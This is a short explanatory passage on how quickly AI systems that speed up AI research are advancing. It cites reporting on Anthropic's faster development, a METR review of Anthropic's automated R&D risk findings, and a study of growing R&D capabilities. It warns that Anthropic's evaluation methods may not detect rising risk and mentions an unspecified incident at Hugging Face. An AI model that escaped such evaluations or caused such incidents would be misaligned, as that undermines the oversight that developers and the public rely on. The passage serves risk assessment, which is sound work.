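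AI is advancing quickly. ABC News' *Anthropic rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls, group says* (2026) reports that Anthropic is developing its systems twice as fast as a year ago. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), which drew on much more private data than the October review, again found that the risk from the July models was low, but also that they had plausibly already crossed Anthropic's early-warning threshold for AI that speeds up AI research.

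Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) report in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* that the abilities of public models that matter for AI research are growing quickly and getting harder to measure. A developer that relies on its models being too weak to cause a catastrophe needs to know when that stops being true. METR was not confident that Anthropic's methods would detect a higher risk, so the first clear sign of one might be another incident like the one at Hugging Face.
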